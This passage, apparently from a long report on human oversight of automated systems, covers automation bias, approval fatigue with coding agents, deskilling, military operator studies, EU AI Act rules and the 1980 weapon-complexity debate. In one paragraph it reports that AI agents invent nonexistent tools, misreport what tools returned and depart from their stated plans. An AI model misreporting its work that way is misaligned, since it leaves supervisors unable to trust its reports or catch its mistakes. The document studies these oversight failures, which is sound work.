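The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.5). The difference in the score that takes confidence into account is borderline, with *p* between 0.05 and 0.06. The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while the weaker AI made recruiters spend about ten seconds longer. This doesn't quite fit the idea that people stop paying attention when the AI is better.

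Jason Collins raises a more serious objection in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). He points out that recruiters using the AI with 85% accuracy were right only 74% of the time, so the AI would have done better on its own. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also suspects that the instructions may have caused the effect. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". If those words made the difference, a company could keep its supervisors alert by describing a good system more cautiously.

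Dell'Acqua doesn't give the share of the AI's mistakes that recruiters caught, but his averages for accuracy and for how often recruiters followed the advice allow a rough calculation. Out of every 100 decisions:

| | Right advice, followed | Right advice, overruled | Wrong advice, corrected | Wrong advice, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% AI | 52 | 23 | 24 | 1 |
| 85% AI | 67 | 18 | 8 | 7 |

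By this estimate, recruiters corrected nearly all of the weaker AI's mistakes but only about half of the better one's, as the simple-systems view predicts. Although the better AI made fewer mistakes, a larger number of its mistakes went uncorrected. However, it is hard to believe that people who were right only 72% of the time without help corrected 24 out of 25 mistakes, so the true difference is probably smaller.

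The table also shows harm caused by supervision itself, which the expression for harm that gets through leaves out. In both groups, recruiters did more damage by overruling good advice than by following bad advice. Even recruiters with the almost perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although Dell'Acqua had told them it was right more than 99% of the time. Closer attention from a supervisor who knows less than the system can therefore make the system less safe.

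Dell'Acqua suggests that a company may get better results from people working with a lower-quality AI, though he would prefer to design AI that keeps people engaged. Bainbridge had already rejected making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, a company could have used the 85% AI without the recruiters. The case for a weaker AI is better where people have knowledge that the AI lacks. Most of the weaker AI's advantage in the experiment came from experienced recruiters, who also did worse than beginners with the almost perfect AI.

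### Readable models and unusual flats

If supervisors miss mistakes because they can't see how a system works, a simple model with a visible formula should help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online each saw one of four versions of the model or worked without it. The model used either two facts about a flat (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its estimate. All four versions gave the same estimate for any given flat, so only the presentation could explain differences among the four groups that used the model. For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction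 and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the formula with two facts were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better, but they didn't follow its good estimates any more closely than other people did. The last two flats were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's estimates for them were much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these estimates than people who couldn't.

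A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave much the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected more of the model's mistakes than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that pointed out the unusual flats, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had given people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

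This counts against the assumption that people will notice a readable model's mistakes because they can follow its reasoning, but not against preferring short formulas to long ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues went back over the first two experiments and found that the visible formula with eight facts had produced the worst results, including the least accurate price estimates. The participants were also members of the public, who were paid a flat $2.50 in the first experiment. A defendant's lawyer has more reason to look for a flaw in the three rules that Rudin's team wrote to replace COMPAS, and a better idea of what a flaw would look like.

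The third experiment matters for AI agents because an approval request shows people the agent's decision before they have made their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that finds people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its answer first, an effect called *anchoring bias*.

### Approving an agent's work

People who supervise AI agents usually have too much to read, with very little of it wrong, and seldom have to watch a display where nothing happens. Mitchell and colleagues use the term *approval fatigue* for the result, in which users keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them.

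Research on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents found that they treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts probably work most of the time and should work more often as agents improve, so people learn to rely on them. But they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when nobody wrote a test for what went wrong. The programmers also felt distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems harder to find and fix. Expertise in a related subject may not help much. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced programmer who relies too heavily on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

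Approval fatigue is difficult to measure from approval rates. If two requests in every 100 are bad, a careful supervisor approves 98% and one who approves everything unread approves 100%. A high rate may mean that people have stopped reading or that the agent makes few bad requests. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, experienced users turn approvals off more often but also interrupt the agent more. These figures are ambiguous for the same reason.

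The mistakes may also become harder to recognise as systems become more capable. A supervisor can compare a prediction with what later happened, but a long report or a program often has no single right answer. Agents also make mistakes that look like normal work, such as inventing a tool that doesn't exist or misreporting what a tool returned. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found efforts to improve models' reasoning made these mistakes more common.

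People also give agents longer jobs. Zhu and Cai discuss a common measure of the length of tasks agents can complete, called the *time horizon*. An agent with a time horizon of four hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Time horizons have grown rapidly, but Zhu and Cai warn that they don't show how long an agent can safely work unattended. Many jobs require a success rate far above 50%.

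Longer jobs and more agents both take up more of the supervisor's time. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to check what one agent produces in a day, and so can check eight agents in an eight-hour day. If the company runs 20 agents, the reviewer can properly read only 40% of the work. A reviewer who notices half the mistakes in what they read will then catch 20% of all the mistakes. The share of mistakes caught can therefore fall because there is too much work to review, even if the reviewer is not bored or too trusting, and solving that problem would take more reviewers rather than rest breaks.

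### When a better system does more harm

In a hypothetical example of how these effects combine, system A is simple and closely supervised. System B makes fewer mistakes, but its supervisor catches a smaller share of them.

| | Tasks | Error rate | Mistakes | Share caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| System B, same work | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 40% | 6 |
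| System B, ten times the work | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| System B, ten times the work, no extra time to review it | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 4% | 96 |

In the last row, the supervisor still reads 1,000 tasks and catches 40% of the mistakes in them, but nobody looks at the other 9,000.

On the same work, B is safer than A even though its supervisor catches only half as large a share of its mistakes. B makes only ten mistakes, and ten of A's already get past its supervisor, so B would do no worse than A even if its supervisor caught nothing. This assumes that a mistake does the same harm whichever system makes it.

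To find out how much more work B can take on, let *N* be the number of tasks, *e* the error rate, *u* the share of mistakes that nobody catches and *c* the average cost of an uncaught mistake. B does less total harm than A as long as

***N*(B) ÷ *N*(A) < [*e*(A) × *u*(A) × *c*(A)] ÷ [*e*(B) × *u*(B) × *c*(B)]**

If uncaught mistakes by A and B are equally harmful, the right-hand side is (0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.01 × 0.6), or about 1.67, which puts the break-even point at about 1,667 tasks. If an uncaught mistake by B is twice as harmful, the break-even point falls to about 833 tasks, and B does more harm than A even on the original 1,000. B's uncaught mistakes could be more harmful if the supervisor catches the obvious ones and misses the serious ones.

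The formula doesn't show how much more work an office would give B. The experiments on recruiters and flats don't either, because the experimenters set the amount of work. The experiments also don't provide values of *u* for an AI agent.

Whether the extra work adds to total harm also depends on who would otherwise have done it. If nobody would have, B's additional mistakes are all new. If people were already doing the other 9,000 tasks and made uncaught mistakes in about 0.56% of them, they would let through about 50 mistakes. A would let through another ten on its own 1,000 tasks, matching B's total of 60. If people's rate of uncaught mistakes is higher than 0.56%, giving everything to B reduces harm.

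The kind of work B does matters as much as the amount. Suppose the original 1,000 tasks stay the same, and B lets through six mistakes in them and 54 in the extra 9,000. If the extra tasks are minor ones, such as sorting email, and a mistake in them does a tenth as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the total harm equals that of 11.4 ordinary mistakes, slightly more than A's ten. If the extra tasks are the office's contracts instead, and a mistake in them does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the total equals that of 546 ordinary mistakes.

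## How far operator skill and training can make up the difference

New technology can reduce the skill a job requires, but it can also make new skills necessary. The research institute RAND noted both effects in a 2005 review of what makes military personnel productive. Which effect matters more to a supervisor depends on the skill.

### What a supervisor has to be good at

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Some clinics now use software that marks anything suspicious on the screen. The doctor then needs three skills:

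- **Doing the task by hand** means finding growths without the software.
- **Understanding the machine** means knowing which growths the software tends to miss, and what it does when the picture is poor.
- **Judging when to override it** means deciding whether a marked spot is a real growth, and whether a stretch of bowel with no marks needs another look.

Automation replaces the first skill in routine work. It creates the need for the second, because there was no machine to understand before. It also makes the third more necessary, since the doctor now contributes mainly where she disagrees with the software.

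Supervisors still need manual skill in case the software fails, and often because they can't check its work without it. A doctor who can't recognise a flat growth won't notice that the software has missed one. Supervisors need less manual skill when the work is much easier to check than to do. You can check a completed crossword without being able to solve it, and a program can check in one pass that a list is sorted. Most of the disagreement about training concerns jobs where checking isn't much easier than doing the work.

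### Ability and experience on the same equipment

*Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) compares 315 soldiers who fought simulated air battles using the same machine, the Patriot air defense system. Of the soldiers, 218 served in Patriot units and 97 had just finished their training. The researchers compared the results with the soldiers' scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a general test of verbal and mathematical ability that American recruits take. The Army sorts these scores into categories, and the table shows the predicted results for three of them.

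| | Category I (highest) | Category IIIA (just above average) | Category IV (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on the sites they were defending, out of 28 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Hostile aircraft destroyed, out of 78 | 53 | 48 | 42 |
| Missiles used for ten correct kills | 20 | 22 | 24 |

Operators in the lowest category allowed 40% more hits than those in the highest and destroyed about a fifth fewer aircraft. Orvis and colleagues concluded that moving up one category improved performance at least as much as another year of experience or frequent training.

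The detailed results, in a table RAND reprints in its review, make experience look more important than that. The table covers 13 outcomes, such as saving missiles or surviving a battle. An effect counts as clear here if it is at least twice its standard error.

| Factor | Clearly better results | Clearly worse results | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher aptitude | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Serving in a unit, compared with having just finished training | 7 | 0 | 6 |
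| More time as an operator | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| More simulator training | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Where serving in a unit made a clear difference, the difference was large. In one scenario, the difference in correct kills was about as large as that associated with 64 percentile points of aptitude. Some of this may be selection, because weak operators may leave their units. But the size of the difference suggests that soldiers learn something from working in a crew that isn't measured by months of service or days on a simulator. The results for simulator training are surprisingly poor, though they show only that more of the training the Army gave at the time didn't help much.

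Tank crews show a similar pattern. *Are Smart Tankers Better?* (Scribner, Smith, Baldwin and Phillips, 1986) analysed 1,131 firing scores, allowing for the type of tank. A RAND review reports that a crew's score rises by 34% if the gunner's score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) goes from the 20th to the 60th percentile, and by 20.3% for the same change in the commander. These figures don't match the coefficients in the review. The crew's score is proportional to the gunner's AFQT score raised to the power 0.205, so tripling the AFQT score multiplies the crew's score by 3^0.205, a gain of about 25% (95% interval roughly 9% to 43%). The same calculation gives 18% for the commander (4% to 33%). It also shows that a gunner with a year in the job scores about 6% higher than one with a month.

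The US Army Research Institute also found a gap of roughly 25% between tank crews from the top two aptitude categories and those from category IV. The aptitude of the commander and the driver explained 19% of the variation in crews' test results. Adding their scores on the Army's test of job skills raised this to 30%, leaving 70% unexplained. Employers can teach job skills but not aptitude, so the extra 11 points are encouraging for training.

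These studies show that identical machines can give quite different results with different people, but not that a well-trained crew with a poor machine would beat a badly trained crew with a good one. None of the studies assigned aptitude or experience at random, and the equipment is decades old.

### Skill on the tasks that automation leaves

Experience matters most on difficult tasks. In one Air Force study that RAND reviews, the most junior mechanics took about 1.5 times as long as the most senior ones to protect equipment from corrosion, but 2.4 times as long to trace a fault. These figures include the time others spent supervising the mechanics. In a test of army communications teams, the most able teams had a 97% chance of finding at least one fault in a system, and teams just above average had an 87% chance. The chances of finding four or more faults were 29% and 8%, respectively.

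This supports Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with the harder part of the job. The remaining work requires more skill on average, even if there is much less of it.

RAND also describes research on 1,741 practice bombing runs by US Marine pilots, some with manual release and some with automatic. Experience mattered almost as much in the automatic drops as in the manual ones, which suggests that automation had not replaced the pilot's skill. The coefficient for career flying hours was −0.117 for manual drops and −0.109 for automatic ones, where a negative number means that more hours went with a smaller miss. Pilots still had to fly the aircraft to the right place, and the automatic release did not help with that.

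Recent practice mattered too. The predicted miss for an F/A-18 pilot was 100 feet after a week without flying and 35 feet after a week with 20 hours of flying. The difference may partly reflect squadrons giving their best pilots more flying time, but it is still a reason to doubt that people who once learned a skill will have it when the machine fails.

### Colonoscopy after AI arrived

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The clinics introduced detection software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before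 it arrived and the three months after.

The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the software, this rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors.

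With the software on, doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, no higher than before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software, because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford University who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks this explanation is hard to support without checking how each trial chose its comparison group. A review of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients found a detection rate of 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. Zhou's hospital tried such software for three months and found no benefit.

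The study has serious weaknesses. The patients in the two periods differed, and adjusting for age and sex may not have removed every difference that mattered. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried. Nobody recorded how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the searching. Zhou considers this an important omission. The fall was also greatest at the clinics with the highest rates beforehand, as you would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't change.

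Even if the software caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. It would be strange for someone with 28 years of experience to lose the skill in three months, especially as the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had no help. Lost skill and lapsed attention have different remedies. People can recover a lost skill through practice, but these doctors were practising constantly. If their attention had slipped, they needed a reason to look harder when they worked without the software. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

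### Learning to code with an assistant

Beginners face a different risk: they may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library none of them knew. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help.

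The group with the assistant scored 50% on average, and the other group scored 67%. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time (*p* = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to check AI-written code. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

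Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task generally did badly. Those who asked it to explain things, or wrote the code themselves and asked only about concepts, did about as well as people without it. But the participants chose their own methods, and those who asked questions may have been the keenest learners. The trial was also small, and it measured what people remembered about one library straight afterwards. The assistant answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin didn't test an agent that writes and runs all the code, which would leave its user even less to work out.

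This result may matter more for supervision than the one from Poland. An experienced doctor who becomes careless still knows what an adenoma looks like, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a job with AI from the beginning may never build the knowledge they would need to step in. A company might not notice for years, because its older staff would still catch the mistakes.

### Experience with AI and the decision to override

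Knowing more about AI doesn't steadily make people better at deciding when to trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after seeing advice from either an AI system or a human analyst.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

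A short course on AI might therefore make supervisors worse, by giving them more confidence than their knowledge justifies. The survey can't confirm this because it measured what people already knew instead of teaching them. Its participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. But professionals can be biased too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made the wrong decision around 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though the information they needed to catch the error was in front of them.

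Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. They may be developing the third skill as they learn which moments need their attention. The pattern could also be due to selection, because people who dislike working this way may give up early. An interruption also isn't necessarily a correction, since an experienced user may stop the agent to add a detail.

The agent also takes on some of the judgement about when a person should step in. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but a supervisor still has to catch the cases where it is confident and wrong.

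Training may also reach a limit when the system is more accurate than its supervisor. According to the World Economic Forum, human experts answer about 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. An expert who overruled the model whenever the two disagreed would bring its score down to 65%. More study might raise the expert's score a little, but probably not to 94%. Understanding the system then becomes more useful to the supervisor than being able to do its job. The supervisor needs reasons to override it that don't depend on knowing the answer, such as a cited source that doesn't exist, a result that fails an independent check, or a type of question the model is known to handle poorly.

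### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act deals with the competence of supervisors in three articles:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Companies that develop or use AI | Staff should have a sufficient level of "AI literacy" for their work |
| 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
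| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 4, in its original form, began to apply in February 2025. The other two were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems that summer. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing job candidates, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The December 2027 date would apply to a recruiter like those in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Many office agents wouldn't fall into either category, because writing reports or software isn't in itself a high-risk use.

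These articles roughly cover understanding the machine and judging when to override it, but say much less about whether a supervisor can do the task by hand. "Necessary competence" could include it, but the Act doesn't define the phrase, and it sets no exam, pass mark or minimum amount of practice for overseers. The European Commission's guidance on Article 4 says companies don't have to measure what their employees know. Aviation is much stricter. A pilot normally needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers.

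The World Economic Forum article argues that the law can guarantee supervisors a chance to intervene, but not that they can still judge whether to do so. It recommends that they show they can override the system and regularly practise working without it. It also proposes asking whether the supervisor could still do the job without the AI. That question suits a doctor or a lawyer better than someone supervising a calculation too fast for any person to do unaided, which another program could check.

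Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to monitor supervisors. An employer could also use planted errors as an exam, with a pass mark of, say, 16 out of 20. Somebody who normally catches 90% of errors would fail about 4% of the time, and somebody who catches only 60% would pass about 5% of the time. The employer would need new errors whenever the system changed.

### What to simplify, what to rehearse and what to automate

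Designers often leave training until the machine is finished. *The Impact of Personnel Quality on Stinger Weapon System Performance*, a US Army study of a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, argues for considering operators much earlier. It used field-test data to estimate how well soldiers in each aptitude category would perform with the weapon. Designers who make such estimates before building a system can find out whether it will work only with people the organisation can't recruit.

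Anyone relying on operator training should also ask whether it will happen. The US Army cut Patriot operators' training before the 2003 Iraq war. Ten years later, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. A machine that is safe only with expert operators becomes less safe when those operators get less training.

Every extra mode, exception or setting in a system is something for the supervisor to learn and then forget, and it is most likely to matter in an emergency. Developers can simplify what the supervisor has to know without making the system less capable. For example, an agent could have one rule for when it asks permission instead of a different rule for each tool. It could also state at the start of a job which parts it can't check for itself.

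Supervisors should rehearse failures that are rare and serious but leave a person enough time to act, because ordinary work won't provide the practice. If a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, a supervisor who handles 20 a day will meet such a failure about once every two years. In RAND's figures for parachute drops from C-130 transport aircraft, the first 25 hours of a co-pilot's simulator training reduced the predicted miss from 170 yards to 125. Going from 75 hours to 100 reduced it by only 10 yards. Modest training for every supervisor may therefore do more good than intensive training for a few. The weak results for Patriot's simulator are a warning that the exercises must resemble the failures.

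Full automation makes sense where a person has only seconds to respond and engineers can show that the automatic response is reliable, as with Auto GCAS in fighter aircraft. It also makes sense where mistakes are easy to reverse and the supervisor makes more of them than the machine. Elsewhere, if designers can find neither a safe automatic response nor a job that a trained person can do, they should give the system less authority.

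When people practise without AI on real work, they lose its benefit on that work. Suppose detection software raises a clinic's detection rate by eight percentage points, as in the review of 44 trials, and the clinic switches it off for one examination in five so that doctors stay in practice. The clinic then finds adenomas in 1.6 fewer patients per 100. Even if this practice completely prevents the six-point drop that the Polish doctors suffered when working alone, the clinic finds adenomas in only 0.06 more patients per 100 if the software breaks down for 1% of examinations. The practice is worthwhile only if it also raises doctors' detection rate with the software on by about two percentage points, and nobody has measured whether it does. Until somebody has, doctors could practise more safely on recorded examinations with known results, where missing an adenoma harms no patient.

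## What complex and simple weapons show about technology and skill

Practice takes time and money. Pilots and tank crews maintain their skills by using their machines, and more complex machines usually cost more per hour to use. Around 1980, Americans argued about whether their armed forces had bought weapons so complex that too little money was left to train the people who used them. A decade later, those forces used many of the same weapons in the Gulf War.

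### The Senate hearing of December 1980

On 4 December 1980, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee chaired by Sam Nunn questioned two Pentagon officials about the problem (*Impact of Technology on Military Manpower Requirements, Readiness, and Operations*, 1980). Nunn began with the two best American fighters, the Air Force's F-15 and the Navy's F-14. On average, only 56% of F-15s and 53% of F-14s were "mission capable" in fiscal year 1979, meaning they could do most of their job even if some equipment was broken.

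Nunn wanted to spend more on defence and keep the American lead in technology. But he thought that many advanced weapons had proved less reliable in the field than planners expected, and that their running costs sharply limited realistic training. The weapons also needed scarce skills, and experienced people were leaving the services. He asked whether the country was using its most advanced technology in too many places.

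The figures of 56% and 53% don't show whether complexity kept the aircraft out of action. A shortage of spare parts can also ground an aircraft, and Nunn himself thought the maintenance budget was probably too small.

### The reformers' case

Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, thought complexity and the shortage of parts were the same problem. The hearing's record includes his briefing, "Defense Facts of Life", which he had presented inside the Pentagon for two years. Other reformers included Pierre Sprey, an analyst who had worked on the early designs of the F-16 and the A-10, and the journalist James Fallows, whose 1981 book *National Defense* brought the argument to a wider public.

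Spinney used "complexity" to mean the number of parts in a system, the variety of ways they are arranged and the difficulty of coordinating them. He considered it a disadvantage because it makes a system harder to understand and therefore harder to adapt when something changes. A complex weapon has to perform well enough to make up for this.

An essay in The New York Review of Books in 1981 explains how Spinney thought the damage built up:

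1. Planners assume that budgets will grow and that new weapons will cost what the estimates say.
2. They commit themselves to complex weapons, which turn out to cost more than expected.
3. They can therefore afford fewer of them.
4. Repairs also cost more than expected, while budget cuts often fall first on the operating funds that pay for spare parts and training.
5. Crews end up with fewer weapons, which are more often broken, and less practice in using them.
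6. The next plan makes the same optimistic assumptions.

Plenty of evidence supported the first step. Spinney found that the defence budget had fallen in real terms in more than half of the previous 30 years and had risen by 7% or more in only three. The Reagan administration was planning on increases of at least 7% every year. In 1973 the Navy expected to build five attack submarines in 1978, but when 1978 came the budget paid for one. According to the essay, Reagan's first budget also raised spending on new weapons by 35% but spending on maintenance by only 4.2%.

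The effect on practice is easy to calculate. Spinney's briefing suggested that an F-15 cost four times as much to operate as an A-10, a simpler aircraft for attacking tanks. The Pentagon replied that the true figure was 2.5. Even at 2.5, a fixed operating budget buys only 40% as many flying hours in the F-15. (The Pentagon also objected that the comparison meant little, because an A-10 can't do an F-15's job.)

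The Carter administration partly accepted the diagnosis. Its last defence plan bought fewer F-16s and A-10s than earlier plans and put more money into flying. The Pentagon expected this to raise each crew's flights from 10–12 a month to about 18 by the mid-1980s.

Spinney wrote that advanced technology and high complexity were different things, and he wasn't arguing against new technology. He wasn't arguing for a smaller budget either, but he wrote that more money could make matters worse if the Pentagon kept spending it the same way.

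### Perry's reply

William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, was the main witness. He testified that the United States had about 10,000 tanks and the Soviet Union had 40,000 to 50,000. To catch up within ten years, American factories would have had to build three or four times as many tanks as planned, even if the Soviets built no more, and the peacetime army would have had to roughly double to operate them. Perry also denied that the Soviets had chosen simple weapons. Their recent fighters had wings that swept back in flight, a complication that the newest American designs avoided.

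He also argued that technology can make weapons "elegantly simple" for the people who use them. Nobody needs to understand semiconductors to use a pocket calculator. He called such technology "transparent", because the user sees the result but not the machinery behind it.

| Technology | Where the complexity goes | What becomes simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Satellites and their clocks | A soldier only has to operate a receiver |
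| Fire-and-forget missile | The missile's own guidance | The crew doesn't have to steer it to the target |
| Laser-guided shell | The shell | An ordinary howitzer becomes a precision weapon |
| Built-in test circuits | The weapon's electronics | The operator presses a button and reads "go" or "no go" |

Repairs could become simpler too. The crew of the aircraft carrier *Eisenhower* needed 48 hours to check its electronic warfare systems, while an automatic test system on the dock did the same job in 30 minutes. Surveys had found that technicians removed parts that weren't faulty in 14% to 35% of repairs, and better tests could prevent some of that waste.

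Perry answered Spinney directly with figures comparing the F-15 with the older F-4E. The F-15 had 202 lubrication points instead of 510, and 106 boxes of electronics instead of 294. Mechanics could change an engine in about 20 minutes instead of more than three hours, though some parts, such as the nose landing gear, took longer. So a more capable machine can also have fewer parts to maintain. But the F-4E was also complicated, so the comparison doesn't show how the F-15 would have compared with the kind of fighter Sprey wanted.

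In October 1980, 18 F-15s flew to Europe and made more than 1,000 flights in 20 days. On average, 79.6% of them were "fully mission capable", a stricter standard than the one behind Nunn's 56%. Perry admitted that such exercises weren't typical of war, because the aircraft sometimes had special deliveries of parts and help from other units. The result shows that the F-15 worked well with enough support, but it is also consistent with the reformers' complaint that supporting such an aircraft costs more than anyone budgets for.

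Perry also objected that simple fighters might lose. In a large exercise, outnumbered pilots who could fight only at close range shot down between one and three opponents for each aircraft they lost. In other tests, F-15s with a clear advantage in radar and missile range often shot down more than ten opponents for each loss, though Perry called the conditions benign.

### What Perry conceded

When Nunn questioned him, Perry gave the reformers some of their best evidence. He said that fighters then in service had performed as well as planners hoped but had been less reliable and harder to maintain. He also explained why cheaper electronics hadn't produced cheaper weapons. The cost of storing one bit of information had halved every two years for 20 years. When a component becomes a hundred times cheaper, designers can cut the cost of the system or put a hundred times as much into it, and Perry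 said that "in most cases we have chosen the latter".

Perry didn't think this was generally a mistake. The American cruise missile weighed about 3,000 pounds because it carried a small, sophisticated computer, so a B-52 could carry 20. The Soviet equivalent weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds, so the same bomber could have carried three or four. The more complicated missile saved the cost of several bombers.

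Perry expected the demand for skilled people to ease little for five to ten years, because the older weapons would stay in service. When Nunn asked whether the Army could accept less able recruits because new weapons were easier to use, Perry said no. Nunn remarked that some of his colleagues had heard the same promises in the 1950s, the 1960s and the early 1970s.

Robert Fossum, who ran the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, agreed even more with the reformers. He suggested buying fewer types of weapon in larger numbers, and replacing one only when the new model was certain to be substantially better. That would also simplify maintenance and training. He later called Spinney's briefing "interesting, provocative, and worthy of more study", and agreed that technology and complexity were different. He thought readiness suffers when engineers stretch existing technology too far to meet a difficult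 requirement.

Fossum also hoped to make practice cheaper. His agency had built a tank gunnery trainer from a commercial videodisc player, which could find any of 54,000 pictures within three seconds. The trainer didn't look much like the inside of a tank, but he argued that a gunner could still learn from a rough picture which target to shoot first and with what ammunition. Perry's written evidence included a trial in which pilots who had trained on an A-10 simulator hit an average of 20% closer to the target than pilots who hadn't.

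By the end of the hearing, nearly everybody wanted advanced parts that made a weapon easier to use and repair. The disagreement had narrowed from whether weapons should be simple or complex to whether the Pentagon, left to itself, would choose such parts.

Transparent technology has a drawback that nobody at the hearing discussed at length. The Pentagon reported that it had roughly halved the training of some electronics technicians over 20 years, because automatic equipment now ran the tests. Technicians learned the tasks and spent less time on how the system worked. That saves money as long as the test equipment is right, but when it is wrong, someone who sees only "go" or "no go" has little other information to work with.

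### The M16 and the AK-47

The rifles of the Vietnam War are the most popular example of a simple weapon beating a sophisticated one. The Soviet-designed AK-47 was famous for firing even when it was dirty. The American M16 jammed so often in 1966 and 1967 that soldiers wrote home about it and Congress investigated.

The M16 wasn't especially complex. Like the AK-47, it uses gas from the fired cartridge to load the next one, and a recruit can learn to operate either rifle quickly. The AK-47 could withstand more dirt and neglect because its parts fit loosely and chrome protects its barrel and chamber from rust. The M16 had a tighter fit, blew gas back into its own mechanism, and at first had no chrome in the chamber.

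In October 1967 a House subcommittee chaired by Richard Ichord put most of the blame on the ammunition. The Army had changed the gunpowder after the designers had finished the rifle. The new powder left more residue and made the rifle cycle faster than intended, and both effects caused jams. The Army had also let the manufacturer test new rifles with the old powder while troops in Vietnam were firing the new one. Many soldiers had no cleaning kit, and some had heard that the rifle hardly needed cleaning.

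The Army then plated the chamber with chrome, fitted a part that slowed the action, handed out cleaning kits and taught soldiers to use them. The rifle became much more reliable, and American forces used versions of it for decades. Because these changes came at about the same time, nobody can say exactly how much each one helped. But the rifle kept its basic mechanism, so complexity can't have been the main problem.

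The AK-47 still had the advantage of needing less from its users and suppliers. The M16 was brittle, like the automation Hawley describes, and failed when people changed its ammunition and neglected its maintenance. A designer who can't count on good maintenance has a reason to prefer the more forgiving machine, even if it performs worse in tests.

### How the coalition lost so few soldiers in 1991

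In the Gulf War, about 795,000 troops from an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost 240 people to the enemy. That loss rate, fewer than one in 3,000, was less than a tenth of Israel's in its very one-sided victory of 1967. Every published forecast of coalition losses was too high, even the closest by a factor of three.

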